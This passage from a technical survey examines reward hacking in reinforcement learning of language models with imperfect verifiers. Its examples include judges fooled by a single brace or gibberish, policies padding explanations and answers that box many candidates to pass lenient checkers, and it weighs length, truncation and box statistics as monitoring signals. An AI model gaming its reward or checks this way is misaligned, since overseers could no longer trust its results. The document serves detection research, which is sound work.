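Every rewarded answer in the geometry run was correct, but the fine-tuned judge in Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier also accepted wrong answers. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. The run in which the training and oracle rewards diverged near iteration 450 used Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and math problems from DeepScaleR. The oracle reward dropped steeply towards the end of that run, and benchmark accuracy collapsed.

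The same judge failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, also a math dataset, the two rewards separated at step 400 of a 700-step run. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers physics, finance and other fields, they separated after about 200 steps, and the gap grew to roughly 0.2. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, then stalled and declined. Even the best Skywork-OR1 checkpoint averaged 55.5 on the math benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for a run that used only rules. The judge must either have hurt accuracy before step 400 or have cut off gains that the rules-only run went on to make.

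The published figures for these runs plot accuracy and reward but not length, so we can't tell whether or when length changed. The only evidence about length comes from the exploit outputs, most of which were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish.

The printed examples show only the extracted answer, which is the part that the judge reads, so they don't show whether the full responses became shorter or longer. The gibberish example is about 200 characters long, which is long for an answer but shorter than most worked solutions. If the policy had dropped its reasoning, both exploits would have shortened the response. If it had kept its reasoning, the brace would have left the length almost unchanged and the gibberish would have increased it modestly. In either case, logging the length of the extracted answer separately would help detect the gibberish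 but not the brace, which is as long as the answer 7.

### How a mean hides two tails

If a policy learns one exploit that shortens responses and another that lengthens them, mean length can stay the same while both spread. Suppose honest responses follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 800 tokens and a standard deviation of 400. If 8 percent of the batch then consists of 10-token responses and 2 percent of 4,000-token gibberish, the mean is still about 801 tokens.

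| Statistic | No exploit | 10 percent exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 800 | 801 |
| Median | 716 | 688 |
| 5th percentile | 329 | 10 |
| 99th percentile | 2,147 | 4,000 |
| Standard deviation | 400 | 631 |

The short responses lower the mean by 63 tokens and the long ones raise it by 64, so it barely changes. The median moves a little because there are more short exploits than long ones. The outer quantiles change greatly because each depends on only one end of the distribution. The standard deviation also rises, but it does not show which end has grown.

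Even a low quantile can miss short exploits while they are rare. The 5th percentile drops to 10 tokens only when short exploits make up more than 5 percent of the batch. At 4 percent it would still be about 240 tokens, which could pass for ordinary variation. The 1st percentile drops as soon as the share passes 1 percent. If the exploit's log-odds grow by 0.1 per step, as in the earlier example, the 1st percentile drops 16 or 17 steps before the 5th.

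Large batches allow more extreme length quantiles. In a batch of 8,192 rollouts, the shortest 0.1 percent is about eight responses. As with a count of short answers, these are weak evidence of exploitation if they all come from one easy problem.

### Length between oracle checks

A periodic oracle check does not depend on length. If the judge accepts every exploit and the oracle rejects every one, the gap between the two rewards is roughly the share of responses that are exploits. A gap of 0.2, as on WebInstruct-Verified, would then mean that about a fifth of the responses were exploits.

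Such a gap is easy to see when the verifier is otherwise accurate. Huang and colleagues also trained on DeepScaleR with xVerify-3B, the discriminative verifier that had resisted their deliberately bad answers, and that run showed no sign of an exploit. Between steps 50 and 550, the training reward rose from 0.433 to 0.556, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 6.9 to 21.7 percent. The training reward was never more than 0.004 above the oracle reward at the reported checkpoints, so an exploit in 1 percent of responses would probably be visible at the next check.

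The oracle check's weakness is that it happens so rarely. The reported checkpoints for the xVerify run are at least 50 steps apart. With the same growth of 0.1 per step, an exploit could go from 0.1 percent to 13 percent of the batch in 50 steps. A run can compute length quantiles at every step, so they could give earlier warning than the oracle if the exploit changes response length, even though they are a much less direct measure.

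Mean response length is enough to show when a policy has abandoned solutions altogether. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plots a run with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge in which response length fell sharply to under 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the starting model surged, unlike in a run that did not collapse. A mean that low is a late warning, because fewer than one response in ten can then have 300 tokens or more, so full solutions have already almost disappeared from the batch.

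### Padding that did not make responses longer

Padding should instead lengthen responses, since the policy adds material that raises its score without improving the answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied padding with an exact oracle in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. In their task, which is not mathematical, a model with 4 billion parameters has to explain why a set of access-policy rules allowed or blocked a request, citing features of the request such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations.

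Each request has ten features, and there are only 124,416 possible combinations. The researchers could therefore compute every smallest set of features that fixes the decision regardless of the others. They call such a set a minimal sufficient reason. For an explanation that cites the features $E$, the oracle reward is based on

$$P = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|E|}, \qquad Q = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

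Here $m$ runs over the minimal sufficient reasons, and $R$ is the set of features that appear in any of them. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that matter, and recall $Q$ measures how fully the explanation covers one reason. The oracle also subtracts penalties for an explanation that exceeds a length limit or names the wrong decision.

One of the weakened verifiers used in training checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so citing extra features never lowered the score. Late in training, one response cited eight features where three determined the decision. If it included all three, it was fully sufficient, but its precision was 3/8 and its $F_1$ was 0.55.

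The researchers trained for 150 steps with each verifier, starting from a model with an oracle reward of 0.731 on policies outside the training set. In one run with the sufficiency check, the verifier's own score reached 0.940 while the oracle reward fell to 0.667. A verifier that rewarded only recall also led to padding. In the table, counts are averages over the first and last 20 steps, and the fourth column gives their ratio.

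| Verifier in training | Features cited | Words | Words per cited feature | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only, first seed | 6.0 to 7.5 | 65 to 57 | 10.8 to 7.6 | 0.667 |
| Sufficiency only, second seed | 5.1 to 8.6 | 68 to 58 | 13.3 to 6.7 | 0.639 |
| Recall only | 6.1 to 7.4 | 70 to 60 | 11.5 to 8.1 | 0.692 |
| Exact, first seed | 5.3 to 3.9 | 65 to 54 | 12.3 to 13.8 | 0.838 |
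| Exact, second seed | 4.0 to 3.8 | 67 to 50 | 16.8 to 13.2 | 0.905 |

The padded explanations cited more features but used fewer words. Length also fell in the exact-reward runs, so an alarm on falling length could not have distinguished them from the runs with padding. An alarm on rising length would have done worse. Only one of the 15 runs ended with a higher word count than it started with, and its verifier had heavy random noise. That run's citation count fell, so it showed no padding.

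Length is a weak signal when there are other runs to compare against. The three padded runs ended at 57 to 60 words, while the others, excluding the run with heavy noise, ended at 37 to 55. But a team training a single model has no such comparison and would find a difference of a few words hard to interpret.

The citation count was a much better sign. Within the first third of training, about 50 steps, the count in the sufficiency runs had separated from the count in every other run. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second implementation, the count rose in all ten sufficiency runs, but the damage varied much more. The loss of oracle reward relative to training with the exact verifier was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. A rising count could therefore be used to identify which exploit the policy had learned, but not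 to predict how much harm it would do.

A benchmark could also have missed the padding. On real access policies the model had not seen in training, the padded explanations had the highest $F_1$ of any variant, 0.779, because citing nearly everything scores well when many features matter. Their precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest. In a math run, the closest equivalent of the citation count would be the number of candidate answers, which can grow without making the response noticeably longer.

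Other exploits do lengthen responses, as some of the collapsing arithmetic runs of Egashira and colleagues showed.

### The cases compared

The best evidence that length can change before the damage is the run on one geometry problem, which gives the order of events but no step counts.

| Case | Verifier | What length did | Speed | Lead over damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One geometry problem, in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Checks the final answer only; the rewarded answer was correct | Mean fell from 510.7 to 45.7 tokens | Mostly within 20 steps | Ahead of benchmark accuracy, number of steps not given |
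| Three datasets, Huang and colleagues | Rules, then a fine-tuned judge | Not plotted; exploit answers were one symbol or gibberish | Rewards separated near steps 200, 400 and 450 | Not measurable |
| Collapsed run, Zhao and colleagues | Judging model | Fell below 30 tokens | Sharp drop | Not established |
| Padded explanations, Arunkumar and colleagues | Checks sufficiency or recall only | Words fell by 12 to 15 percent, compared with 17 to 25 percent under the exact verifier | Over 150 steps | None from length; citation counts separated within about 50 steps in the sufficiency runs |
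| Planted phrases in arithmetic, Egashira and colleagues | Exact check with a planted error | Rose in some collapsing runs | Not established | Not established |

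## Length and truncation changes without an exploit

Response length can also quadruple or halve in runs where nobody has found an exploit, sometimes with a temporary dip in accuracy. The main causes are longer reasoning, the loss function, the token limit and the choice of problems. An alarm on length has to account for all of them.

### Longer reasoning

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek reported that the model's average response length and benchmark performance rose together, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). DeepSeek's paper, quoted in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), says the model came to generate "hundreds to thousands of tokens" while it reflected on its steps and tried alternatives. Smaller models showed the same pattern. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), DeepSeek-Math-7B's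 responses grew from about 300 to over 1,200 tokens in 80 iterations, and its performance more than tripled.

Later work casts doubt on whether the added length itself helps. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding length directly in instruction-tuned vision-language models made responses much longer but left accuracy about the same. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to a trillion parameters and found that responses kept getting longer even on simple questions the policy already answered correctly. They call this *length inertia*. When they raised the token limit of a 104-billion-parameter model from 16k to 32k, average length nearly doubled but the reward barely improved.

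Part of that growth must have spread from other questions, because a question that every rollout solves contributes nothing to the reward signal.

*Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) gives the choice of training problems as one reason why length drifts upward when nothing penalises it. Developers often remove easy problems to make training more efficient. The remaining problems need longer solutions, so the responses that earn rewards tend to be long, and the policy may also produce long responses to problems that don't need them.

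Their second reason comes from information theory. Let $X$ be the problem, $Y$ the policy's final answer and $Z_t$ the first $t$ tokens of its response. Then

$$H(Y \mid X, Z_{t+1}) \le H(Y \mid X, Z_t)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about $Y$. On average, each further token makes the final answer more predictable or leaves it as it was. A policy can therefore reduce its uncertainty by writing more before it commits to an answer, and a reward that depends only on the answer puts no price on the extra tokens.

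The inequality is weaker than it looks, because empty padding satisfies it with equality and a policy can be quite certain of a wrong answer. It explains why nothing keeps responses short, but something else must make them longer, such as the selection of hard problems.

Longer reasoning usually appears in the logs as a slow rise in response length over many steps. To check whether this growth is healthy, *SimpleRL-Zoo* plots the truncation rate next to the average length of responses that ended on their own. For most of its models, truncation stayed below 5 percent while that average rose steadily. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had a high truncation rate and an average that fluctuated widely, so its longer responses did not reflect better reasoning.

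### Length bias in the loss function

Leaving the probability ratio and clipping aside, GRPO's averaging within each rollout gives every token of rollout $i$, which has $|o_i|$ tokens, the weight

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

Suppose a group of four contains two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each with an advantage of −1. Dividing the advantage by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. The update therefore penalizes each token of the short answer ten times as heavily, including the token that ends it. This division favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones.

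*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which replaces $|o_i|$ with a constant, such as the token limit, and removes the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset with both algorithms. Length rose with reward in both runs, but when reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow out of control. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on benchmarks were also much shorter. Using PPO instead does not necessarily avoid the bias. The researchers found the division by response length in five open-source PPO implementations, including those in verl and OpenRLHF, although PPO's published formula does not contain it.

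Whether the division lengthens responses overall depends on the rest of the group. Suppose the two correct answers have 550 tokens each, all four responses start out equally likely, and each response is a separate choice for the policy. Without the division, the two wrong answers lose probability at the same rate and mean length stays at 550. With it, the 100-token answer loses probability ten times as fast, and the mean rises. If the two correct answers had 100 and 1,000 tokens and the wrong ones 550, the mean would fall. Under the same simplification, the direction for any group is given by

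$$\text{change in length} \;\propto\; \overline{\left(\frac{1}{|o|}\right)}_{\text{wrong}} - \overline{\left(\frac{1}{|o|}\right)}_{\text{correct}}$$

where each bar is an average over the wrong or the correct responses. Without the division, the direction depends on the mean length of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones. Dr. GRPO therefore still lengthens responses when longer solutions are more often right, which fits the early part of its run.

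This calculation also bears on a claim in *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) that hard training sets lengthen responses because they produce more wrong rollouts. A group's advantages sum to zero, so having more wrong rollouts does not give them more total weight. Hard problems may lengthen responses mainly because their correct solutions are long. Wrong responses do matter, though, since in *RL in Name Only?* (2025), fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses led to longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct ones alone.

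Experiments disagree about which loss makes responses grow. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, found that averaging the loss within each response first let length and entropy rise in an unhealthy way, because long gibberish got too small a penalty per token. They switched to a loss that weights every token equally. Tang and colleagues instead found that equal token weights made responses much longer, while dividing by response length kept their length flat. The models, algorithms and data all differed, and the calculation above allows both outcomes, so the loss function alone is not enough to predict the direction of drift.

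### Two datasets, one model, opposite trends

Clipping can strengthen the length bias. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO, computes one probability ratio per response and clips whole responses. In common settings the clipping band's upper limit is looser than its lower one, so clipping removes more rejected responses than accepted ones. The accepted responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

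*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying each response's term by the response's length. This changes the weight of each token from $s_iA_i/|y_i|$ to $s_iA_i$, where $s_i$ is the response's probability ratio and $|y_i|$ is its length. After training with this variant, LUSPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 3,940 tokens on the validation set, compared with 2,611 under GSPO. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 11,014, compared with 6,757. Both models also scored higher on math benchmarks with LUSPO.

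The researchers also trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, with GSPO. Its responses became steadily shorter during training on ViRL39K, a collection of science and chart questions. When they added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of competition-style math problems, responses became longer. They attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning the math problems require.

Accuracy hardly depended on whether responses got shorter or longer. Averaged over six multimodal benchmarks, the starting model scored 39.2 percent, while the GSPO model whose responses had shortened and the one whose responses had lengthened both scored 43.6. The paper calls the shortening a collapse, but accuracy still rose, so an alarm on falling length would have stopped a run that was making progress.

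### The token limit

The truncation rate is the share of rollouts that reach the token limit before finishing. These rollouts usually contain no final answer, so they earn no reward even when their reasoning is sound. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one is a correct solution that needs 8,500 tokens under a limit of 8,192, and four of the other seven pass. The correct solution would earn a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.77 if it could finish, but truncation gives it a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. The update then makes that sound reasoning less likely, much as it does when a verifier rejects a correct answer.

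Yu and colleagues regard these penalties as noise in the reward and tried two remedies. *Overlong filtering* leaves truncated rollouts out of the loss, so they count neither for nor against the policy. In a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-32B, it raised the score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 percent. The second remedy, the *soft overlong punishment*, adds a penalty that grows as a response nears the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1, & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

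Here $L_{\max}$ is the limit, 20,480 tokens in the DAPO runs, and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the penalty zone, 4,096 tokens. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −0.5 at 18,432. Since DAPO gives correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, a correct response of 18,432 tokens receives a total reward of 0.5. When the researchers added this penalty to a run that already had filtering and a wider clipping band, the AIME score rose from 38 to 41 percent.

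The two remedies leave opposite patterns of response length in the logs. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both on an arithmetic puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. Filtering led to the longest responses, probably because overlong ones were not penalized, and the soft penalty led to the shortest. Neither improved accuracy in this test.

Whether filtering helps also depends on the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA researchers trained on math in stages, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. Filtering clearly helped at 8K, where about 30 percent of responses initially ran over. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K the model did better without it, scoring 71.4 rather than 70.2 percent on AIME 2024 and 48.0 rather than 45.1 on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test. The 1.2-point difference on AIME is small, given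 that each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The researchers argue that penalising overruns adds less noise as the limit rises, and that at 32K the penalty leads the model to write more concisely within the limit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that the developers of Skywork-OR1 similarly trained without filtering after it brought no benefit at long limits.

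A new limit also changes the length statistics immediately, before the policy has learned anything. Suppose 70 percent of a policy's responses are spread evenly between 1,000 and 7,000 tokens, and the other 30 percent would end between 8,192 and 14,000 if they were not truncated.

| Statistic | Limit of 8,192 | Limit of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation rate | 30% | 0% |
| Median length | 5,286 | 5,286 |
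| Mean length | 5,258 | 6,129 |
| Mean length of finished responses | 4,000 | 6,129 |
| 90th percentile | 8,192 | 12,064 |
| 99th percentile | 8,192 | 13,806 |

Only the median is unchanged, because fewer than half of the responses were truncated. Under the lower limit, the 90th and 99th percentiles are already at 8,192 and would not change if an exploit began to fill the window with gibberish. Only the truncation rate, and eventually the mean, would change. A comparison across a change of limit should therefore use quantiles that truncation did not affect under either limit.

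The policy then adapts to the new limit over many steps. In the 8K stage of the NVIDIA run, mean length fell from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000 by about step 600, and benchmark performance dropped during the same period. On AIME 2025, the model scored 48.4 percent before this stage and 44.6 percent after 1,200 steps of it. Length and accuracy also fall together when a policy stops writing out its solutions. But after the following 16K stage, the model scored 56.7 percent, while a model that had skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8 percent.

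Responses grew to fill the limit in Tang and colleagues' work, but this does not always happen. According to the survey of reproductions, responses in the DAPO run settled at about 5k tokens under a limit of 16k, and those in Light-R1, another reasoning model, settled at about 9k under a limit of 24k.

### Harmless shortening

Some responses are long because the model repeats a check or restarts a finished argument, and it often reaches the length limit before it gives an answer. Training can remove this repetition without reducing math ability.

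Bounhar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, with GRPO for 1,050 steps. They kept many moderately easy problems in the training set and limited responses to 16k tokens, with no length penalty. At the start, more than 15 percent of responses hit the limit. Mean length and the truncation rate then fell together, while accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 33 to about 70 percent.

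Most of that gain probably came from solutions that now finished in time. The researchers also tested the models with a limit of 42k tokens, which lets long solutions finish. On AIME 2025, the starting model then scored 73.3 percent (22 of 30 problems) with an average of 21,090 tokens, and the trained model scored 60.0 percent (18 of 30) with 10,604. The gap could be chance, but it does not suggest that the model had become better at these problems. After a second stage on harder problems, the trained model scored 70.0 percent with 9,368 tokens. The shortening therefore looks like a clear improvement under the lower limit but a possible loss under the higher one, so a validation score used to judge a change in length should come from a test with a limit high enough for long solutions to finish.

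It is also unclear how much of the change came from the easy problems. The 16K limit changes the results in the same direction, as the NVIDIA run showed with an 8K limit.

Easier data can lower mean response length without any change in the policy. With the 42k limit, the starting model averaged 1,792 tokens on GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school problems, and 21,090 on AIME 2025. Shifting 10 percentage points of a batch from AIME-level problems to grade-school ones would lower its mean by about 1,900 tokens. Mean length can also rise while responses to each problem stay the same, if a run drops groups in which every rollout passes and logs only the groups it keeps. As the policy improves, the filter removes more of the easy problems. Logging lengths before the filter avoids this.

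Developers can also shorten responses on purpose, with a soft penalty like DAPO's or between training stages. After their first stage, Tang and colleagues picked the shortest correct response to each question, had the model cut redundant parts and fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened responses. In the log of such a run, response length drops suddenly where the next stage begins.

A fall in response length is poor evidence that the verifier makes mistakes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compares Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B runs with clean rewards to runs with random reward errors at a rate of 0.1. Median length fell along similar curves in both conditions, although this comparison could miss a small effect of the noise.

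### What length alone can distinguish

Timing helps identify changes that developers caused. A new limit, dataset or penalty shifts the statistics at a step recorded in the run's configuration, whereas an exploit that spreads by reinforcement grows over several steps. However, the policy then adapts gradually to the new setting, which can resemble a spreading exploit. The new setting could also make an exploit increase reward for the first time, so a known configuration change does not rule one out.

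The lengths of the shortest responses help distinguish concise solutions from answers given without a solution. In Bounhar and colleagues' run, mean length fell while the minimum rose, because the policy stopped producing its longest responses but still wrote out its reasoning. If a policy switches to bare answers, the minimum and the lowest quantiles fall to a few tokens. A low quantile is more reliable than the minimum, which depends on a single response.

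The truncation rate does not separate these two cases. It falls when a policy stops rambling and also when it stops solving problems, since a ten-token answer never reaches the limit. The speed of shortening is also weak evidence, because it depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the variety of problems. Responses became 91 percent shorter in 58 steps in the bare-answer run on one geometry problem, and about 20 percent shorter in 600 steps in the NVIDIA run.

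Increases in length are harder to interpret because different causes can produce similar length and reward curves. With GRPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues saw length keep rising as the reward levelled off, and they traced this to a bias in the loss function. Tang and colleagues saw length rise quickly with a flat reward in a run with a loose format rule, and they found endless garbled text after the answer in the outputs. Splitting length by reward would help identify the first case, because the bias lengthens mainly wrong answers. Measuring how much text follows the answer would reveal the second.

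Small changes in length are ambiguous as well, because a policy may shorten its responses by the same twenty tokens whether it omits a needless check or a necessary last step.

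## Boxed answers, answer tags and text after the answer

When a policy starts writing two final answers instead of one, the number of boxed answers doubles, but mean length hardly changes because each response grows by only about ten tokens. Whether the extra box can earn a reward depends on how the verifier extracts the answer, so the increase can be a serious warning or harmless, depending on the verifier.

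### From a response to a verdict

Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360. The reference answer is 24, because 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The policy writes a 200-token response with three boxes. It starts with a guess, `\boxed{12}`, then factorises 360 and reaches `\boxed{24}`. It then wrongly states that this count leaves out 1 and 360, and ends with `\boxed{26}` and a closing sentence.

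A rule-based verifier searches the text for `\boxed` and matches the braces, so a fraction inside a box stays whole. It then selects a box, cleans up its content and compares the result with the reference answer, 24. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, a checker for math training, has separate functions for these steps. One returns the last boxed expression, or nothing if there is no box. Another strips the box command, and a list of substitutions deletes words such as "a" and "an". The rule checker of Cai and colleagues, which runs inside the verl library, also takes the last box.

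In this example, the verdict depends on how the checker selects the answer. A checker that reads only the first box (12) or only the last box (26) rejects the response. One that accepts any matching box finds 24 and accepts the response, which is a false positive because the policy's final answer is 26.

Math-Verify finds answers with regular expressions (text search patterns). Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *xVerify* that such patterns often pick the wrong expression from a long response full of intermediate results. Developers can find out which rule their configuration follows by grading the divisor response three times, using 12, then 24, then 26 as the reference answer. A first-box checker accepts only 12, a last-box checker accepts only 26, and an any-box checker accepts all three.

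### What each rule lets through

| Rule | False positive it permits | What changes in the log |
|---|---|---|
| First box | A lucky guess that the rest of the response contradicts | The first answer moves towards the start, and the text after it may shrink |
| Last box | An empty box, or several values in one box, if the comparison is loose | More empty boxes, or more values per box |
| Any matching box | A list of candidate answers | More boxes and more distinct values |

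Under a first-box rule, text after the policy's first answer cannot affect the reward. In one small experiment, a researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to evaluate sums and print the result after a marker of four hash signs. The model printed the marker first and explained itself afterwards. In one output it gave 41 as the answer and then correctly worked out 31. During training the explanations shrank and accuracy fell from 31 to 16 percent. The researcher fixed the order by prompting with worked examples that put the reasoning first. The checker in the failed run had no planted error, so an answer-only oracle would have shown no gap, as in the geometry run, but the position of the marker would have revealed the problem from the first step.

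Answer tags can fail in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), a model earned a reward for putting the correct answer to a medical multiple-choice question between answer tags. It learned to reveal the answer early, without detailed reasoning, and to put reasoning outside the prescribed tags. If the early answer appears in plain text, the position of the answer tag may not change, so a log also needs to record where the answer first appears and the share of tokens outside the tags.

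The last-box rule leaves less room for exploits, because with an exact comparison any response that passes must have the right value in its last box. Looser comparisons weaken this protection. If the code only tests whether one string contains the other, `\boxed{12 or 24}` passes if either number is correct, and an empty box always passes because every string contains the empty string.

This rule can also encourage extra boxes that are not exploits. Suppose 30 percent of responses hit the token limit, and a provisional answer written earlier would be correct in 40 percent of them. The policy can raise its pass rate by 12 percentage points by boxing that answer. Boxes per response and distinct values both rise, as they would if the policy were listing candidates, but every additional reward is for a correct answer.

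Under the any-box rule, a policy can raise its pass rate by boxing several candidate answers. If its top answer is right 40 percent of the time and its second answer 20 percent, boxing both raises the pass rate from 40 to 60 percent. Answers on the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. At seven tokens per box, a response could list all of them in 7,000 tokens, within the 8,192-token limit that Huang and colleagues used.

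The any-match rule makes errors even before a policy learns to exploit it. In a second small experiment, a researcher sampled 500 solutions to GSM8K grade-school word problems from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and applied three extraction rules to each. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified each solution's final answer, and by that standard 140 solutions were correct and 360 were wrong.

| Extraction rule | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
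|---|---|---|
| Correct number anywhere in the text | 57 of 360 | 5 of 140 |
| Last number in the text | 5 of 360 | 12 of 140 |
| Number inside answer tags | 2 of 360 | 96 of 140 |

The first rule accepted 16 percent of wrong solutions, mostly because small numbers turn up by chance in the working. In a check of 50 solutions, the judge's labels matched the researcher's on 48. The model had not yet been trained on any of these rules, so the 57 false positives are a baseline that training could increase.

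### Definitions

Let a response have $L$ tokens and $n$ boxes, where box $j$ runs from token $s_j$ to token $e_j$. In the divisor example, suppose the first box occupies tokens 6 to 10 and the last box ends at token 180.

| Statistic | Definition | Divisor example |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes per response | $n$ | 3 |
| Distinct boxed values | Number of different non-empty values, counting equivalent forms once | 3 |
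| Empty boxes | Number of boxes with no content | 0 |
| Position of the first answer | $s_1/L$ | 0.03 |
| Tokens after the first answer | $L - e_1$ | 190 |
| Tokens after the final answer | $L - e_n$ | 20 |

The same definitions work for answer tags, with each pair of tags treated as a box.

The number of distinct boxed values is more informative than the number of boxes. A solution may box 1/2 and then restate it as 0.5, which gives two boxes but one value. The logging code therefore has to compare values using the verifier's own equivalence test. If it compares strings, a policy that often restates its answers will look as if it were guessing. The logging code should also split any box that contains several values, or the whole list will count as one.

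It helps to log the length of the text after both the first and the last answer. If a response reaches an answer and then prints fifty more boxes, almost no text follows the last box, so $L - e_n$ looks normal while $L - e_1$ is large.

The last three statistics are undefined for responses without a box, so the set of responses they average over changes as the policy learns to use boxes. The share of responses without a box therefore needs to be logged separately.

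Some exploits leave all of these statistics unchanged, such as Egashira and colleagues' word triggers and the hint copying that Moya and colleagues trained.

### Empty boxes in an untrained model

The repeated empty boxes that a judge accepted in the earlier example probably reflect a habit the model had before reinforcement learning, though they are easy to mistake for the result of an exploit. Cai and colleagues introduce their examples as failures seen during reinforcement learning on math, but they label this output as coming from the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model on MATH-500.

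Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, saw something similar in the same model. They measured repetition on MATH-500 as the share of the response taken up by its longest repeated passage. Repetition was high at the start, mainly because of formatting errors such as stacked box commands. After 15 training steps the problem was gone, and repetition stayed low for the rest of training. This happened both with a reward for correct answers and with a reward for format and length.

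If a batch contains many stacked boxes at step 0, they come from the starting model, and the verifier determines whether they persist. A rule checker rejects empty boxes, so the behaviour dies out. A judge that accepts empty boxes rewards a behaviour that is already common, and by the growth equation a common exploit takes over quickly. The warning sign is that the number of stacked boxes does not fall over the first few dozen steps.

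This model improved less when trained with an LLM judge than with the rule checker. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, its average score on six math benchmarks rose from 25.2 percent before training to 41.1 percent with the rule checker and 29.6 percent with the judge. Empty boxes can't be identified as the cause of the gap from these averages alone, since a judge can make many other errors.

A slightly stricter check, which covers more cases, is to test whether the box contains valid mathematics. Xin and colleagues do this for their format reward using SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. An empty box, `x +* 2` and an interval with a missing bracket all fail. The single opening brace that fooled the fine-tuned judge of Huang and colleagues would also fail, as would most of the gibberish. The share of final answers that do not parse is therefore worth logging wherever the verifier is a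 language model. It has little use as an alarm with a rule checker, which normally rejects such answers.

### Text after the answer

Models often keep writing after they have answered. Wu (2025) tracked the number of tokens after the boxed answer, which Wu calls the *verbose length*, while training the base model Qwen2.5-3B on MATH12k. Each run lasted one epoch of 93 steps, with four responses per question and a limit of 1,500 tokens. Wu tried several reward functions and three algorithms (GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO).

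In every configuration, the average reward, the test score and the chance of solving a problem in four attempts stopped improving before step 30, which would usually suggest that the runs had finished learning. The verbose length kept falling, although the reward included no term for reducing it.

Most of the excess text came from a small proportion of extremely long responses, which became rarer during training. Responses that contained code tended to run on longer, and code also became less common. Wu does not establish why the reward had this effect. One possibility is that a long continuation sometimes includes another boxed answer, perhaps to a new problem the model has made up. A last-box checker would grade that answer and reject the response, so training would discourage running on.

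The mean number of tokens after the answer is a poor summary because a few long responses dominate it. If 2 percent of responses have 1,000 tokens after the answer and the rest have five, the mean is about 25. If the share of long responses falls to 0.5 percent, the mean drops to about 10, a fall of 60 percent, although 98 percent of responses have not changed. The share of responses with more than, say, 100 tokens after the answer measures this change more directly.

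Wu's result also suggests that a change in a format statistic while the reward is flat does not always warrant an alarm, because in these runs the change was an improvement. A rise in text after the answer would be more suspicious, as in the run where Tang and colleagues found endless garbled text there.

### Learning the format

Early in a run, much of the gain in accuracy can come from formatting. Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with a reward that doesn't use the reference answer and gives 1 to a response that has a box with valid mathematical content and 0 otherwise. For the first 15 steps, this format-only reward raised benchmark accuracy as fast as a reward for correct answers did. Those steps accounted for about 85 percent of the total improvement. After that, the format-only model stopped improving.

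To get past this plateau, the researchers added a reward for length:

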